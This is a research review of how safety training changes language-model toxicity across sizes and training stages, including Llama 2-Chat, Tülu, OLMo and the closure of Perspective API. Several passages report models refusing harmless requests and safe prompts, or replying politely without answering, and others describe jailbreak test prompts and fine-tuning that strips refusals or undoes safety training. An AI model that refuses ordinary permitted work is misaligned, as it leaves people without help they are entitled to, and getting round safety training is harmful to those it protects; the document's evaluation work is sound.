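ToxiGen was hard enough to draw toxic outputs from some trained models. In the same tests, the "instruct" versions of Falcon 7B and MPT 7B gave toxic outputs 7.89% and 16.33% of the time, compared with 14.53% and 22.32% for their base models. Llama 2-Chat's zeros may still overstate its safety. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a case study of the Llama 2-Chat safeguards, hypothesizes that such results on public datasets come more from overfitting than from effective mitigation. Llama 2-Chat also sometimes refuses harmless requests, and a refusal is unlikely to count as toxic.

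### Sentiment before and after training

Meta also compared the tone of the base and chat models, using a test that could show differences at every size. The models continued the openings of Wikipedia sentences about people from various groups, and a sentiment tool scored each opening and its continuation together from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive). The averages below are calculated from the *Llama 2* results for four racial and ethnic groups and for American actors and actresses.

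| Parameters | Base | Chat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0.35 | 0.49 | 0.13 |
| 13 billion | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| 34 billion | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.06 |
| 70 billion | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

Training shifted the smallest model's tone the most. The base models started at similar levels, so the difference comes mostly from the chat models. This is weak evidence about toxicity, because a continuation that wasn't abusive can still become more cheerful, but it gives no sign that training affected larger models more.

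### Human ratings on adversarial prompts

For a harder test, Meta collected 1,351 single-message prompts and 623 longer conversations designed to draw unsafe answers. Three people rated each answer from 1 (severe violation) to 5 (safe and very helpful). An answer counted as a violation if a majority rated it 1 or 2.

Meta shows the violation rates for each model size in bar charts and describes them as low for all Llama 2-Chat models. *llama we doing this again*, a LessWrong post about the release, puts Llama 2's rate at about 4% and ChatGPT's at about 7%, and suggests the difference reflects extreme caution more than better defences.

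The text of *Llama 2* gives 3.88 for Falcon and 4.45 for the 34-billion-parameter chat model. It appears to present these as violation percentages, but the same sentence also compares average ratings, and both numbers would make sense as ratings out of 5. If 4.45% is the violation rate, that is about 88 of the 1,974 prompts, with a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points. Two model sizes would then have to differ by roughly 1.3 percentage points for the difference to be unlikely to be due to chance.

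Across the models tested, longer conversations led to more violations than single messages. Falcon did particularly well on single messages, largely because it wrote only a sentence or two, but it did much worse in conversations.

The ratings also cover much more than toxicity, including unqualified advice, where Llama 2-Chat had relatively many violations, sometimes because it left out a disclaimer such as "I am not a professional". Meta warns that its content standards probably favour its own models. Without ratings for the base models, even exact violation rates would not show how much the training reduced violations at each size.

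Meta reports progress over time for one size, the 7-billion-parameter model. Repeated red teaming and retraining reduced the number of successful attack prompts per person per hour from 1.8 to 0.45. These figures compare versions of the model during development, not the base model with the final one.

### The Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity test

The chat models differed more clearly on a test built from real conversations. In *Realistic Evaluation of Toxicity in Large Language Models*, Luong, Le and colleagues (2024) started with a million conversations between the public and 25 language models. They kept 6,571 opening prompts that had drawn responses a classifier labelled hateful. They then gave these prompts to five models, including the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat, and kept the 2,546 that drew the highest Perspective scores. Many of these prompts are jailbreaks.

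The table gives Perspective scores multiplied by 100 for Llama 2-Chat and for Orca 2, another open model family.

| Measure | Llama 2-Chat 7B | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Llama 2-Chat 70B | Orca 2 7B | Orca 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 23.0 | 18.3 | 17.9 | 41.8 | 43.3 |
| Severe toxicity | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.4 | 20.5 | 23.3 |
| Identity attack | 8.0 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| Insult | 12.6 | 9.9 | 9.7 | 27.5 | 28.1 |
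| Profanity | 15.8 | 11.9 | 10.7 | 38.2 | 42.0 |
| Threat | 5.7 | 5.0 | 4.6 | 16.6 | 15.7 |

The largest Llama 2-Chat model has the lowest score on all six measures, and the smallest has the highest of the three. Luong and colleagues praise the largest for its low overall toxicity but also write that the smallest outperforms the other models on all six measures, which is true only if the comparison leaves out the two larger Llama 2-Chat models. Their description of the experiment lists only the 7-billion-parameter version, so they may have written that claim before adding the other two.

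Most of the improvement in overall toxicity is between 7 and 13 billion parameters, where the score drops from 23.0 to 18.3. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 25 points, which is a guess, the difference between two models would have a standard error of about 0.7. That drop would then be far too large to be chance, but the drop from 18.3 to 17.9 could easily be. A difference in the KL penalty can't explain the larger drop, because Meta used the same β for the 7 and 13 billion parameter models.

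The choice of prompts may explain some of the gap between the 7-billion-parameter model and the larger ones. The 7-billion-parameter model was used to help select prompts that drew toxic answers, so the test may include more of its weaknesses than those of the larger models. Orca 2 provides a rough check, because its 7-billion-parameter version was also used to help select the prompts and its 13-billion-parameter version was not. The larger Orca 2 model still scored worse on four of the six measures, so selection does not always make the smaller model look worse, though it could have widened the gap for Llama 2-Chat.

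A model can score high without failing on safety. One harmless prompt asks for a sonnet about three brothers in which the middle one calls the eldest "Stupid". A model that writes it will score higher than one that refuses.

Luong and colleagues also tested the 7-billion-parameter chat model on prompts made from seven ToxiGen statements each. Its average toxicity score was 11.8 out of 100. This is compatible with Meta's rate of 0.00%, because a toxicity rate ignores scores below the classifier's threshold, so scores can vary considerably even when the rate is zero. On 630 prompts from the new test that had low toxicity scores, the same model gave 129 answers that scored above 0.3, a stricter cutoff than the usual 0.5, on at least one of the six measures.

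The system prompt can affect toxicity as much as the training does. When the researchers gave OpenChat the safety prompt that Meta wrote for Llama 2-Chat, its toxicity score fell from 0.54 to 0.27. Meta lists this kind of prompt among the settings for its human evaluations, so Llama 2-Chat's low violation rates may partly reflect the prompt.

As in Meta's human ratings, there are no results for the Llama 2 base models, so the larger chat models' lower scores could come from a larger reduction in toxicity or from base models that were already less toxic on these prompts. The second explanation seems less likely for the 7 and 13 billion parameter models, because the 13 billion parameter base model was the more toxic of the two on ToxiGen. But ToxiGen's prompts are too different from these to rule it out.

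### Did unfiltered pretraining data make safety training easier?

Meta says that models pretrained on less aggressively filtered data needed fewer safety examples to become reasonably safe. This is plausible, because a model trained on abusive text may more easily learn from those examples what to avoid. But *Llama 2* gives no figures for the claim and no comparison with the same model pretrained on more aggressively filtered data.

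Meta's experiment with different amounts of safety data doesn't test whether pretraining on unfiltered text reduces the number of safety examples a model needs, since every variant started from Llama 2, which was pretrained on unfiltered text. A proper test would require pretraining two models of the same size, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and counting how many safety examples each needed to reach the same toxicity rate. Repeating the test at several sizes would show whether larger models benefit more from pretraining on abusive text.

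## Open instruction-tuned suites and newer model families

Some developers publish a model after each stage of its training, so anyone can measure which stage reduces toxicity. The most useful series for this purpose is Tülu, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. The institute further trains other developers' base models, mostly Meta's Llama, on public data at several sizes.

In these open models, the choice of training examples affects toxicity much more than the number of parameters does. In several of them, SFT produces most of the reduction, before preference training begins. The evidence about preference data is weaker, because the main experiment that varies it uses only one size from each model family.

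### SFT on Llama 1 from 7 to 65 billion parameters

In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) introduced the first Tülu models. They fine-tuned Llama 1 on each of twelve public instruction datasets and on two mixtures. The human mixture contains only text written by people. The Tülu mixture adds three datasets with text from OpenAI's models, including ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations that users shared online. These models had no preference training, so their results show the effect of SFT alone.

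The researchers tested each model on 500 hateful ToxiGen prompts for each of 14 groups. The table gives the percentage of outputs that a classifier labelled toxic and, in brackets, the reduction in percentage points from the base model.

| Training examples | 7 billion | 13 billion | 33 billion | 65 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 85.4 | 82.6 | 85.7 | 85.4 |
| Human mixture | 51.8 (33.6) | 76.9 (5.7) | 34.5 (51.2) | 25.3 (60.1) |
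| ShareGPT | 5.5 (79.9) | 2.5 (80.1) | 0.1 (85.6) | 0.6 (84.8) |
| Tülu mixture | 10.6 (74.8) | 0.1 (82.5) | 3.0 (82.7) | 7.7 (77.7) |

The base rates are far above the 22% to 23% that Meta reported for the same models, at least partly because this test uses only the hateful prompts.

The four base models are about equally toxic, but how the reduction in toxicity changes with size depends on the training data. Training on ShareGPT reduced toxicity by about 80 points or more at every size. The Tülu mixture reduced it most at the two middle sizes. The human mixture reduced it much more at 65 billion parameters than at 7 billion, but hardly at all at 13 billion.

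The answers in the training data made a large difference to toxicity. Of the twelve datasets, Alpaca pairs 52,002 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, and GPT4-Alpaca pairs the same instructions with answers from GPT-4. At 7 billion parameters, the model trained on Alpaca gave toxic outputs 63.2% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the one trained on GPT4-Alpaca. At 13 billion, the rates were 58.1% and 1.2%. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that models trained on such data overfit to refusals and decline to write anything even moderately toxic.

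The base models received the ToxiGen prompts as plain text to continue, while the fine-tuned models received them inside a chat template with a request to complete them. The template alone can't explain the reductions, because models trained on Code-Alpaca, a set of programming tasks, also received the template and still gave toxic outputs 84% to 92% of the time.

Small differences between sizes in the table may not be meaningful. About half of the smallest Tülu model's toxic outputs came from prompts about Native Americans, where its rate was 75.6%. For ten of the other 13 groups, the rate was below 4%. Prompts about one group resemble each other, and each model always chose its most probable next token, so the same toxic pattern can recur in hundreds of outputs. The 7,000 outputs per model therefore carry much less information than 7,000 independent ones would.

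The researchers also trained four different base models of about 7 billion parameters on the Tülu mixture:

| Base model | Before SFT | After SFT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 85.4% | 10.6% | 74.8 points |
| Llama 2 | 77.3% | 39.9% | 37.4 points |
| OPT | 83.3% | 53.6% | 29.7 points |
| Pythia | 82.7% | 56.9% | 25.8 points |

The reduction ranged from 26 to 75 points across models with almost the same size and identical training examples. The amount of pretraining text doesn't explain which models improved more, since Llama 2 had twice as much as the 7-billion-parameter Llama 1 and improved only half as much. This variation is another reason not to compare sizes across families.

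### What DPO added in Tülu 2

In *Camels in a Changing Climate*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2023) assembled a better SFT mixture, fine-tuned Llama 2 on it, and then applied DPO using preference data from UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 judged the answers instead of people. The preference data, learning rate and number of passes were the same at all three model sizes, which makes this one of the better-controlled series.

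The table gives toxicity rates on ToxiGen. The base-model rates come from the first Tülu paper, which used the same test but covered only the two smaller Llama 2 models.

| Parameters | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Reduction from base | Reduction from SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 77.3% | 7.0% | 0.5% | 76.8 points | 6.5 points |
| 13 billion | 85.7% | 1.7% | 1.1% | 84.6 points | 0.6 points |
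| 70 billion | — | 0.5% | 0.2% | — | 0.3 points |

SFT accounted for 70 points of the 77-point reduction in toxic output at 7 billion parameters, and 84 of the 85 points at 13 billion. DPO then reduced toxicity most in the smallest model, mainly because SFT had left that model the most toxic. The log-odds shift from DPO was 2.7 at 7 billion parameters, 0.4 at 13 billion and 0.9 at 70 billion, so it doesn't grow with size either, though this measure is unreliable when rates are so close to zero.

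The reduction from the base model is 8 points larger at 13 billion parameters than at 7 billion. But the larger model's toxicity also started 8 points higher, and its log-odds shift is slightly smaller (6.3 against 6.5), so there is no sign that the training worked better on it.

Low toxicity after DPO also depended on earlier training. Ivison and colleagues copied their DPO recipe from Zephyr-Beta, a 7-billion-parameter model that also learned from UltraFeedback. On the same test, Zephyr-Beta gave toxic outputs 64.0% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the Tülu model of that size. Despite the similar preference training, Zephyr-Beta had started from a different base model, Mistral 7B, and had different SFT examples.

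Results also differed among 70-billion-parameter models built on Llama 2. Xwin-LM, whose training included reinforcement learning, scored 12.7%, compared with 0.2% for Tülu 2 with DPO and 0.0% for Llama 2-Chat.

### Safety scores for Tülu 3 and OLMo

Newer suites tend to report broader safety scores, which count harmful assistance as well as abusive language. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports average scores on six safety tests, where higher is safer, for the Tülu models built on Llama 3.1 and for Meta's own Instruct versions. After DPO, the Tülu models went through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example on a maths problem.

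| Model | 8 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 75.2 | 76.5 |
| Tülu 3 after DPO | 87.2 | 89.0 |
| Tülu 3 after RLVR | 85.5 | 88.3 |

The training recipe affected scores much more than model size did. With the same training, the larger model, which has almost nine times as many parameters, scored between 1.3 and 2.8 points higher than the smaller one. At a given size, models trained with the Tülu recipe scored between 10 and 13 points higher than those trained with Meta's.

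Like the harder tests of Llama 2-Chat, these scores don't measure the reduction from the base model. Neither do the harmful-response rates in a system card (a developer's description of a released model and its testing) if the card covers only finished models.

OLMo, the Allen Institute's own family, is more open than Llama because the institute also publishes the pretraining data, but the institute didn't train every size with the same settings. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the 13-billion-parameter model's RLVR runs allowed up to 200,000 training episodes, twice as many as the 7-billion-parameter model's, and used a different learning rate and KL penalty. The institute trained the 32-billion-parameter model later, with separately chosen settings and a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Any difference in toxicity between these sizes could therefore come from the settings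 rather than from model size.

The next generation shows the effect of each training stage more clearly, but at only one size. The safety tables for the 7-billion-parameter models in *Olmo 3* (2025) start with the SFT stage, so they omit the base model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) adds the base model and compares two branches trained from it. Instruct models answer directly, and Think models write out their reasoning first. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers on two sets of risky requests.

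| OLMo 3 7B | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, final | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, final | 7.6% | 15.3% |

From base to final model, the rate of unsafe answers fell by 35 points for Instruct and 31 for Think on SORRY-Bench, and by 26 and 20 points on AILuminate. SFT produced nearly all of the reduction in both branches, and DPO then raised the rate. Reinforcement learning lowered it again on SORRY-Bench. The final Think model was slightly safer there than after SFT, but the final Instruct model was still less safe than after SFT. The two branches ended with different rates despite sharing a base model and parameter count. Their training data and objectives differed, so the reasoning itself may not be the cause.

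### Toxic text in the preferred answers

Preference training can also fail to reduce toxicity because the training data contains abuse. Li and colleagues trained their three sizes of Pythia, and Llama 7B, on about 100,000 comparisons from Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset. Toxicity rose slightly after SFT and fell by about the same amount after PPO or DPO. The net change differed between models and was probably within the margin of error.

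The result was similar for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and for system prompts that asked the model to follow human morals and those that encouraged rudeness. Li and colleagues reported the toxicity scores only in graphs, so the reduction at each size is hard to compute.

Their explanation is that SFT and preference training learn different things from the same data. SFT copies the preferred answers, including any toxic ones. PPO and DPO learn from the contrast between preferred and rejected answers, and the rejected ones are usually more toxic. To check this, the researchers scored the training data with Perspective API:

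| Answers in the training data | Average toxicity score | Share scoring above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.13 | 5.7% |
| Rejected | 0.18 | 8.6% |

The contrast is in the right direction but weak. At most about 14% of pairs contain an answer that is toxic by this threshold, and fewer if some pairs contain two. The remaining 86% or more contain no toxic answer, so the model learns little from them about avoiding abusive language. InstructGPT's training comparisons probably had the same problem.

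It's unlikely that the toxicity scores stayed flat because the training had no effect on the models. Averaged over the four models, the share of immoral actions that the model failed to recognize as wrong fell from 57% to 38% after PPO and 40% after DPO. Even in the largest Pythia model, which had a very low learning rate, perplexity (a measure of how unpredictable its text is) fell from 6.55 before training to 6.08 after SFT and 5.92 after PPO. The drop from PPO was larger than in the smallest Pythia model.

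Li and colleagues expect similar results in larger models because earlier research found that larger models aren't inherently more trustworthy. This is an extrapolation, and their experiment can't rule out that a larger model would learn more from the small share of pairs that contain toxic text.

### The audit of the Helpful and Harmless dataset

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* found a related problem in the same dataset. The researchers read about 4,200 of the conversations that crowdworkers had chosen as the less harmful option, a tenth of the total. They judged that 43.7% were harmful and had been chosen because the alternative was worse. In another 44.5%, the model was harmless only because it misunderstood the question, wrote nonsense or otherwise failed to perform. Just 11.8% contained a proper refusal or a useful explanation of why the request was harmful.

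These labels are partly subjective. When the researchers had 400 conversations labelled a second time, agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the proportions barely changed.

They then trained GPT-2 Large (about 0.8 billion parameters), OPT 2.7B and Pythia 2.8B with SFT and DPO on three versions of the data. The first had only the helpfulness comparisons, and the second was the full dataset. The third left out every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young", which removed about 4% of the data.

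On toxic prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, GPT-2's toxicity probability over 25 samples was 54% with the helpfulness data and 16% with the full dataset, which adds harmlessness comparisons. The same change lowered the probability from 60–65% to 44–49% for OPT and Pythia. GPT-2, the smallest model, improved most, but it also belongs to a different family from the other two, so its larger drop is weak evidence about the effect of size.

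This may be compatible with the results of Li and colleagues, who found almost no net change in Pythia with preference data from the same source. They measured change from the base model, while the audit compared two trained models. If training on helpfulness alone makes a model more toxic, adding harmlessness data could bring toxicity back to about the base model's level.

In GPT-2, filtering out the identity terms raised toxicity probability from 16% to 24% on toxic prompts and lowered it from 4% to 2% on non-toxic ones. The researchers had expected this pattern, but they found no significant difference in OPT or Pythia, where the figures changed by at most 3 percentage points. They trained each combination only once, so the GPT-2 result could be particular to that run.

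The models learned from the failed answers as well as the good ones:

| Model | Unsafe prompts refused, helpfulness data → full data | Safe prompts refused, helpfulness data → full data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 0.1% → 61.2% | 0.1% → 33.7% |
| OPT 2.7B | 1.0% → 62.5% | 0.1% → 26.0% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1.4% → 44.2% | 0.1% → 16.0% |

The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of GPT-2's outputs after training on the full dataset and in 0.1% after training on the helpfulness data alone. The model was often apologizing for not understanding. Asked how to terminate a contract, Pythia replied that it didn't understand the question. Some of the reduction in toxicity may therefore come from models learning to reply politely without answering.

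### Ordinary fine-tuning can undo the reduction

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* also compared the developer-tuned versions of six small models with versions trained further on Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions and answers that doesn't intentionally contain anything toxic. The researchers made one pass over this data, using a low-compute method that adjusts only a small set of added parameters.

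The models were tested on 2,400 prompts: 1,000 random RealToxicityPrompts openings, 1,000 severely toxic ones, and 400 about race, gender, age or religion. A hate speech classifier labelled one output per prompt.

| Model | Base | Developer's tuned version | After Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 9.2% | 6.3% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.8% | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| Gemma 2B | 5.0% | 1.1% | 8.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 6.6% | 0.6% | 6.0% |
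| Phi-3 mini | — | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Phi-3.5 mini | — | 3.9% | 6.4% |

The developers' own training lowered toxicity by 3.9 and 6.0 points in the two Gemma models and by 2.9 and 3.7 points in the two Llama models. The Gemma reductions are also larger as ratios and in log-odds, although these models have only about 2 billion parameters. Differences between Google's and Meta's training are a more likely explanation than the Gemma models' small size.

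Fine-tuning on Dolly then raised toxicity in every model except Llama 2. It reversed most of the earlier reduction in Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and left the first Gemma model more toxic than its base. On severely toxic openings, that Gemma model's toxicity rate rose from 1.5% to 14.6%. This fits the first Tülu results, in which SFT on Dolly left Llama 1 with toxicity rates of 72% at 7 billion parameters and 79% at 13 billion. Dolly apparently contains few examples that teach a model to avoid abuse.

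The toxicity of models that other people had fine-tuned and shared online was just as hard to predict. An "uncensored" version of Llama 2-Chat had a toxicity rate of 10%, higher than the base model's. A version of Gemma 2 from which someone had tried to remove refusals had a rate of only 0.8%.

The type of further training also seems to matter. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) compared models before and after additional training on various tasks. SFT made their answers substantially more harmful, while RLVR had a negligible effect, and this held across base models and sizes. RLVR rewards correct answers rather than training the model to imitate example answers, so it may preserve more of the earlier safety training.

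### Training data and parameter count compared

The first Tülu results allow a rough estimate of how much the training examples and model size each affect toxicity. They cover 14 sets of training examples (the twelve datasets and two mixtures), each used to train models of 7 and 13 billion parameters. An analysis of variance splits the differences among the 28 toxicity rates into a part due to the examples, a part due to size, and a remainder that neither explains on its own.

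| Models compared | Training examples | Size | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 sets of examples, 7 and 13 billion parameters | 92% | 1% | 7% |
| 3 sets of examples, 7 to 65 billion parameters | 76% | 8% | 17% |

The second row uses the human mixture, ShareGPT and the Tülu mixture, which cover all four model sizes. In both comparisons, the remainder is larger than the share due to size, so the effect of adding parameters depends on the training examples, chance, or both. From 7 to 13 billion parameters, toxicity fell with nine of the 14 training sets and rose with five.

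These shares depend on what the researchers chose to compare. The datasets range from programming exercises to ChatGPT conversations, and with a narrower selection, model size would account for a larger share. Some datasets also overlap, since the mixtures contain several of the individual ones. Most importantly, they are all SFT data, so the calculation does not directly measure the effect of preference data.

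The closest evidence on preference data comes from the Helpful and Harmless audit, where adding the harmlessness comparisons lowered toxicity probability by 11 to 38 points within a single model. That is far more than the differences between sizes in most of the trained series, although the tests differ. Preference data probably also matters more than parameter count, but Zephyr-Beta shows that the effect of preference data can't be judged separately from the effects of the base model and the SFT examples.

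Size still made a clear difference in one series. Ivison and colleagues compared their new SFT mixture with the old one on Llama 2, before any DPO:

| Parameters | Old mixture | New mixture | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 39.9% | 7.0% | 32.9 points |
| 13 billion | 18.7% | 1.7% | 17.0 points |
| 70 billion | 0.0% | 0.5% | −0.5 points |

With the old mixture, toxicity fell from 39.9% to zero as the models grew, so the new mixture had less toxicity to remove from the larger models. That difference is partly due to measuring toxicity in percentages, though. In log-odds, the new mixture helped the 13-billion-parameter model slightly more than the 7-billion-parameter one (2.6 against 2.2). The old mixture also didn't produce this decline in Llama 1, where the 65-billion-parameter model was more toxic than the 13-billion-parameter one.

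## Floor effects, changing classifiers and refusals

Many preference-trained models produce almost no text that a toxicity classifier flags. After preference training, the Tülu 2 models have toxicity rates between 0.2% and 1.1% on ToxiGen, and Llama 2-Chat's rate is about zero. Rates this low make it hard to tell whether training worked better at one model size than at another. Changing the classifier can also affect the results, because a later version can score the same text differently. Refusals can lower or raise a toxicity rate, depending on how the classifier scores them. Each of these problems can create a false trend with model size or hide a real one.

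### What a rate of zero means

Suppose that a model's outputs are toxic with probability p, independently of one another. The chance of seeing no toxic output in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the toxicity rate. A model with no toxic outputs in 100 attempts could still have a rate of 3%.

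To apply the bound to Llama 2-Chat, we need the number of ToxiGen prompts. The appendix to *Llama 2* doesn't state it, but we can infer it from the toxicity rates for 13 demographic groups, because only certain group sizes fit percentages given to two decimal places. The rates for Asian people, for example, fit a group of 883 prompts, where one toxic output is 0.11%. The 13 groups add up to about 7,590 prompts per model, fewer than the rough figure of 10,000 used earlier to estimate sampling error.

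Meta says it used a cleaned version of ToxiGen from *An Empirical Study of Metrics to Measure Representational Harms* (Hosseini, Palangi and Awadallah, 2023). Hosseini et al. started with about 10,000 human-labelled statements and kept the 6,541 for which all the annotators agreed on the target group. That number differs from 7,590, which suggests that Meta used a slightly different set. With 6,541 prompts, the upper bounds below would be about 16% higher.

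| Llama 2-Chat | Toxic outputs | 95% upper bound on toxicity rate | Smallest log-odds shift that fits the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 0 | 0.04% | 6.5 |
| 13 billion | 0 | 0.04% | 6.8 |
| 34 billion | 2 | 0.08% | 5.8 |
| 70 billion | 1 | 0.06% | 6.3 |

The counts are inferred from the group percentages, and the last column treats the base models' rates as exact.

These results are not enough to rank the four sizes. If three toxic outputs fell at random among four equally safe models, at least two would land on the same model 62.5% of the time. The log-odds shifts are only lower bounds, and the shifts for the two models with no toxic outputs have no upper bound. A model with a true toxic output rate of 0.01% would produce no toxic outputs on this test 47% of the time, and a model with a tenth of that rate would do so 93% of the time.

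The real uncertainty is larger, because prompts about the same group resemble each other, so the outputs are not fully independent. The bound also covers only what the classifier can detect. *From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* used the same kind of classifier as Meta, trained for the study, and it labelled none of the study's Llama outputs toxic. With 5,376 outputs per model, the 3/n rule would put the toxicity rate below 0.06%, but human annotators had judged 9% of the 70-billion-parameter chat model's outputs to be harmful refusals.

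### Getting away from zero

A study that only added prompts of the same kind would need about 235,000 per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between true rates of 0.01% and 0.02%, at the usual 5% significance level. With harder prompts that raised the rates to 10% and 12%, about 3,800 would be enough. The Thoroughly Engineered Toxicity test shows that harder prompts can reveal a difference between Llama 2-Chat 7B and the larger Llama 2-Chat models, though researchers should not use one of the models under comparison to select the prompts.

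Worst-of-k scores also move results away from zero. If 0.01% of outputs are toxic, the chance of at least one toxic output in 25 samples is about 0.25%. But taking 25 samples per prompt requires 25 times as many outputs, and when samples are independent, the worst-of-k score gives no more information than counting every toxic output. It can also push base models' scores towards the upper limit, where nearly every prompt produces at least one toxic output.

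The average maximum score can be more useful than the share of scores above a threshold. Two models with average maximum scores of 0.1 and 0.3 may both never reach 0.5, so a threshold of 0.5 would treat them as identical.

Human ratings can distinguish a good answer from one that is merely safe. On Meta's five-point scale, a 3 means that an answer broke no safety rule but was unhelpful or had another major flaw. Falcon had a low violation rate, but its short answers received many 3s. Meta's raters agreed closely about Llama 2-Chat, averaging 0.92 on Gwet's AC2, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect. They agreed less about models with many violations, so some of the agreement about Llama 2-Chat may arise because obviously safe answers are easy to recognize.

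### When the classifier changes

Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective API, retrained the tool from time to time without giving users version numbers or access to old versions. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured the effect on published results by rescoring the same texts.

Pozzobon and colleagues began by rescoring the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. Gehman and colleagues had scored them by September 2020. The number of toxic prompts fell from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a 49% decrease, but the decrease calculated from their counts is 46%. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed in the other direction. After rescoring, the top quarter of the toxicity scale contained 5,228 full sentences instead of the original 25,000.

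Many of the score changes look like corrections. The score for an opening about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club, fell from 0.87 to 0.01. "Arthropods are invertebrate animals that" fell from 0.84 to 0.11. Some openings with swear words inside longer words went from low scores to high ones. But old and new results can't be compared, even if the classifier has improved.

Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored outputs from 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark from Stanford that adds new models over time. HELM was only about six months old, but the share of outputs labelled toxic changed for 13 models, and 24 models changed rank. Three OpenAI models show how this can affect a comparison by size:

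| Model, smallest to largest | Published toxicity rate | Rate after rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| text-babbage-001 | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 10.7% | 9.0% |
| text-davinci-002 | 10.1% | 10.1% |

The largest model goes from the least toxic of the three to the most toxic, although none of the outputs changed. The differences are small and the largest model comes from a later generation, so neither ranking is good evidence of how model size affects toxicity.

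Retraining the classifier did not shift every score equally, so subtracting one score from another does not cancel its effect. Rescoring a few months after publication lowered expected maximum toxicity from 33.2% to 23.6% for UDDIA, a method that makes a model less toxic by adjusting its word choices as it writes. But compared with other methods, UDDIA looked worse after rescoring, and domain-adaptive training looked better.

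Rescoring the outputs but keeping the 2020 labels for the prompts creates another error. The "toxic" group then includes thousands of prompts that the newer classifier classifies as harmless, so models look less toxic than they would with new prompt labels.

HELM also counts identical toxic continuations of a prompt only once. Each model writes five continuations per prompt, so if all five are the same toxic text, HELM records one toxic output out of five, or 20%. *Llama 2* reports that RLHF makes answers to factual prompts less varied. If it also makes toxic continuations less varied, HELM's rule could make preference training look more effective than it is.

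### What a Perspective score represents

In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied the tool. They point out that Jigsaw normalized its scores on a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean a 90% chance of toxicity when toxic text is much rarer than in that dataset.

If a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for a dataset that is half toxic, a score of 0.9 multiplies the odds of toxicity by 9. For a base model with a true toxicity rate of 20%, the odds rise from 0.25 to 2.25, a probability of 69%. For a trained model with a true rate of 1%, they rise from 0.0101 to 0.091, a probability of 8%. Outputs with the same high score are therefore much more likely to be false alarms after training, which makes the reduction in toxicity look smaller than it is.

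Output length can also affect toxicity scores. Hartmann and colleagues report that Perspective API scores only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit missing from Jigsaw's published documentation. The limit hardly affects 20-token continuations, but a 512-token answer in English is about 2,000 characters long. A classifier that stopped after 501 characters could miss abuse that followed an opening disclaimer like those from the larger Gemma 3 models.

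### Perspective API's closure and its replacements

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* says that Perspective API will remain active until December 31, 2026, and that Jigsaw will not directly help users move to another tool. Jigsaw stopped accepting requests for access and higher usage limits after February. As of early October, researchers with access can still score text.

Researchers don't have time to rescore much of the literature before Perspective API shuts down. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used the API to evaluate GPT-2, gives the free limit as one query per second. At that rate, scoring 25 continuations for each of the 100,000 prompts in RealToxicityPrompts takes 29 days per model, so someone who started in early October could finish fewer than three models. Scoring a sample of 10,000 outputs takes less than three hours.

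Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective API scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts to find where its scores differ from Perspective's. But they can't use the archive to find out how Perspective would have scored a future model's outputs.

No single tool has taken its place. These are the main options that Hartmann and colleagues discuss:

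| Tool | How it defines toxicity | Problem for comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify | learned from three datasets that Jigsaw published for competitions | tends to score profanity as toxic whatever the intent |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 13 fixed categories | the default name can point to a changed model |
| Llama Guard, ShieldGemma | a written policy supplied with the text | different policies can give different results |

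Llama Guard and ShieldGemma are guard models, language models trained to check text for harmful content. Researchers also use general-purpose language models as judges by giving them written instructions. For either kind of model, a small change in the instructions can alter the results, so researchers need to publish the exact wording. Open model weights help because anyone can keep and rerun the same version.

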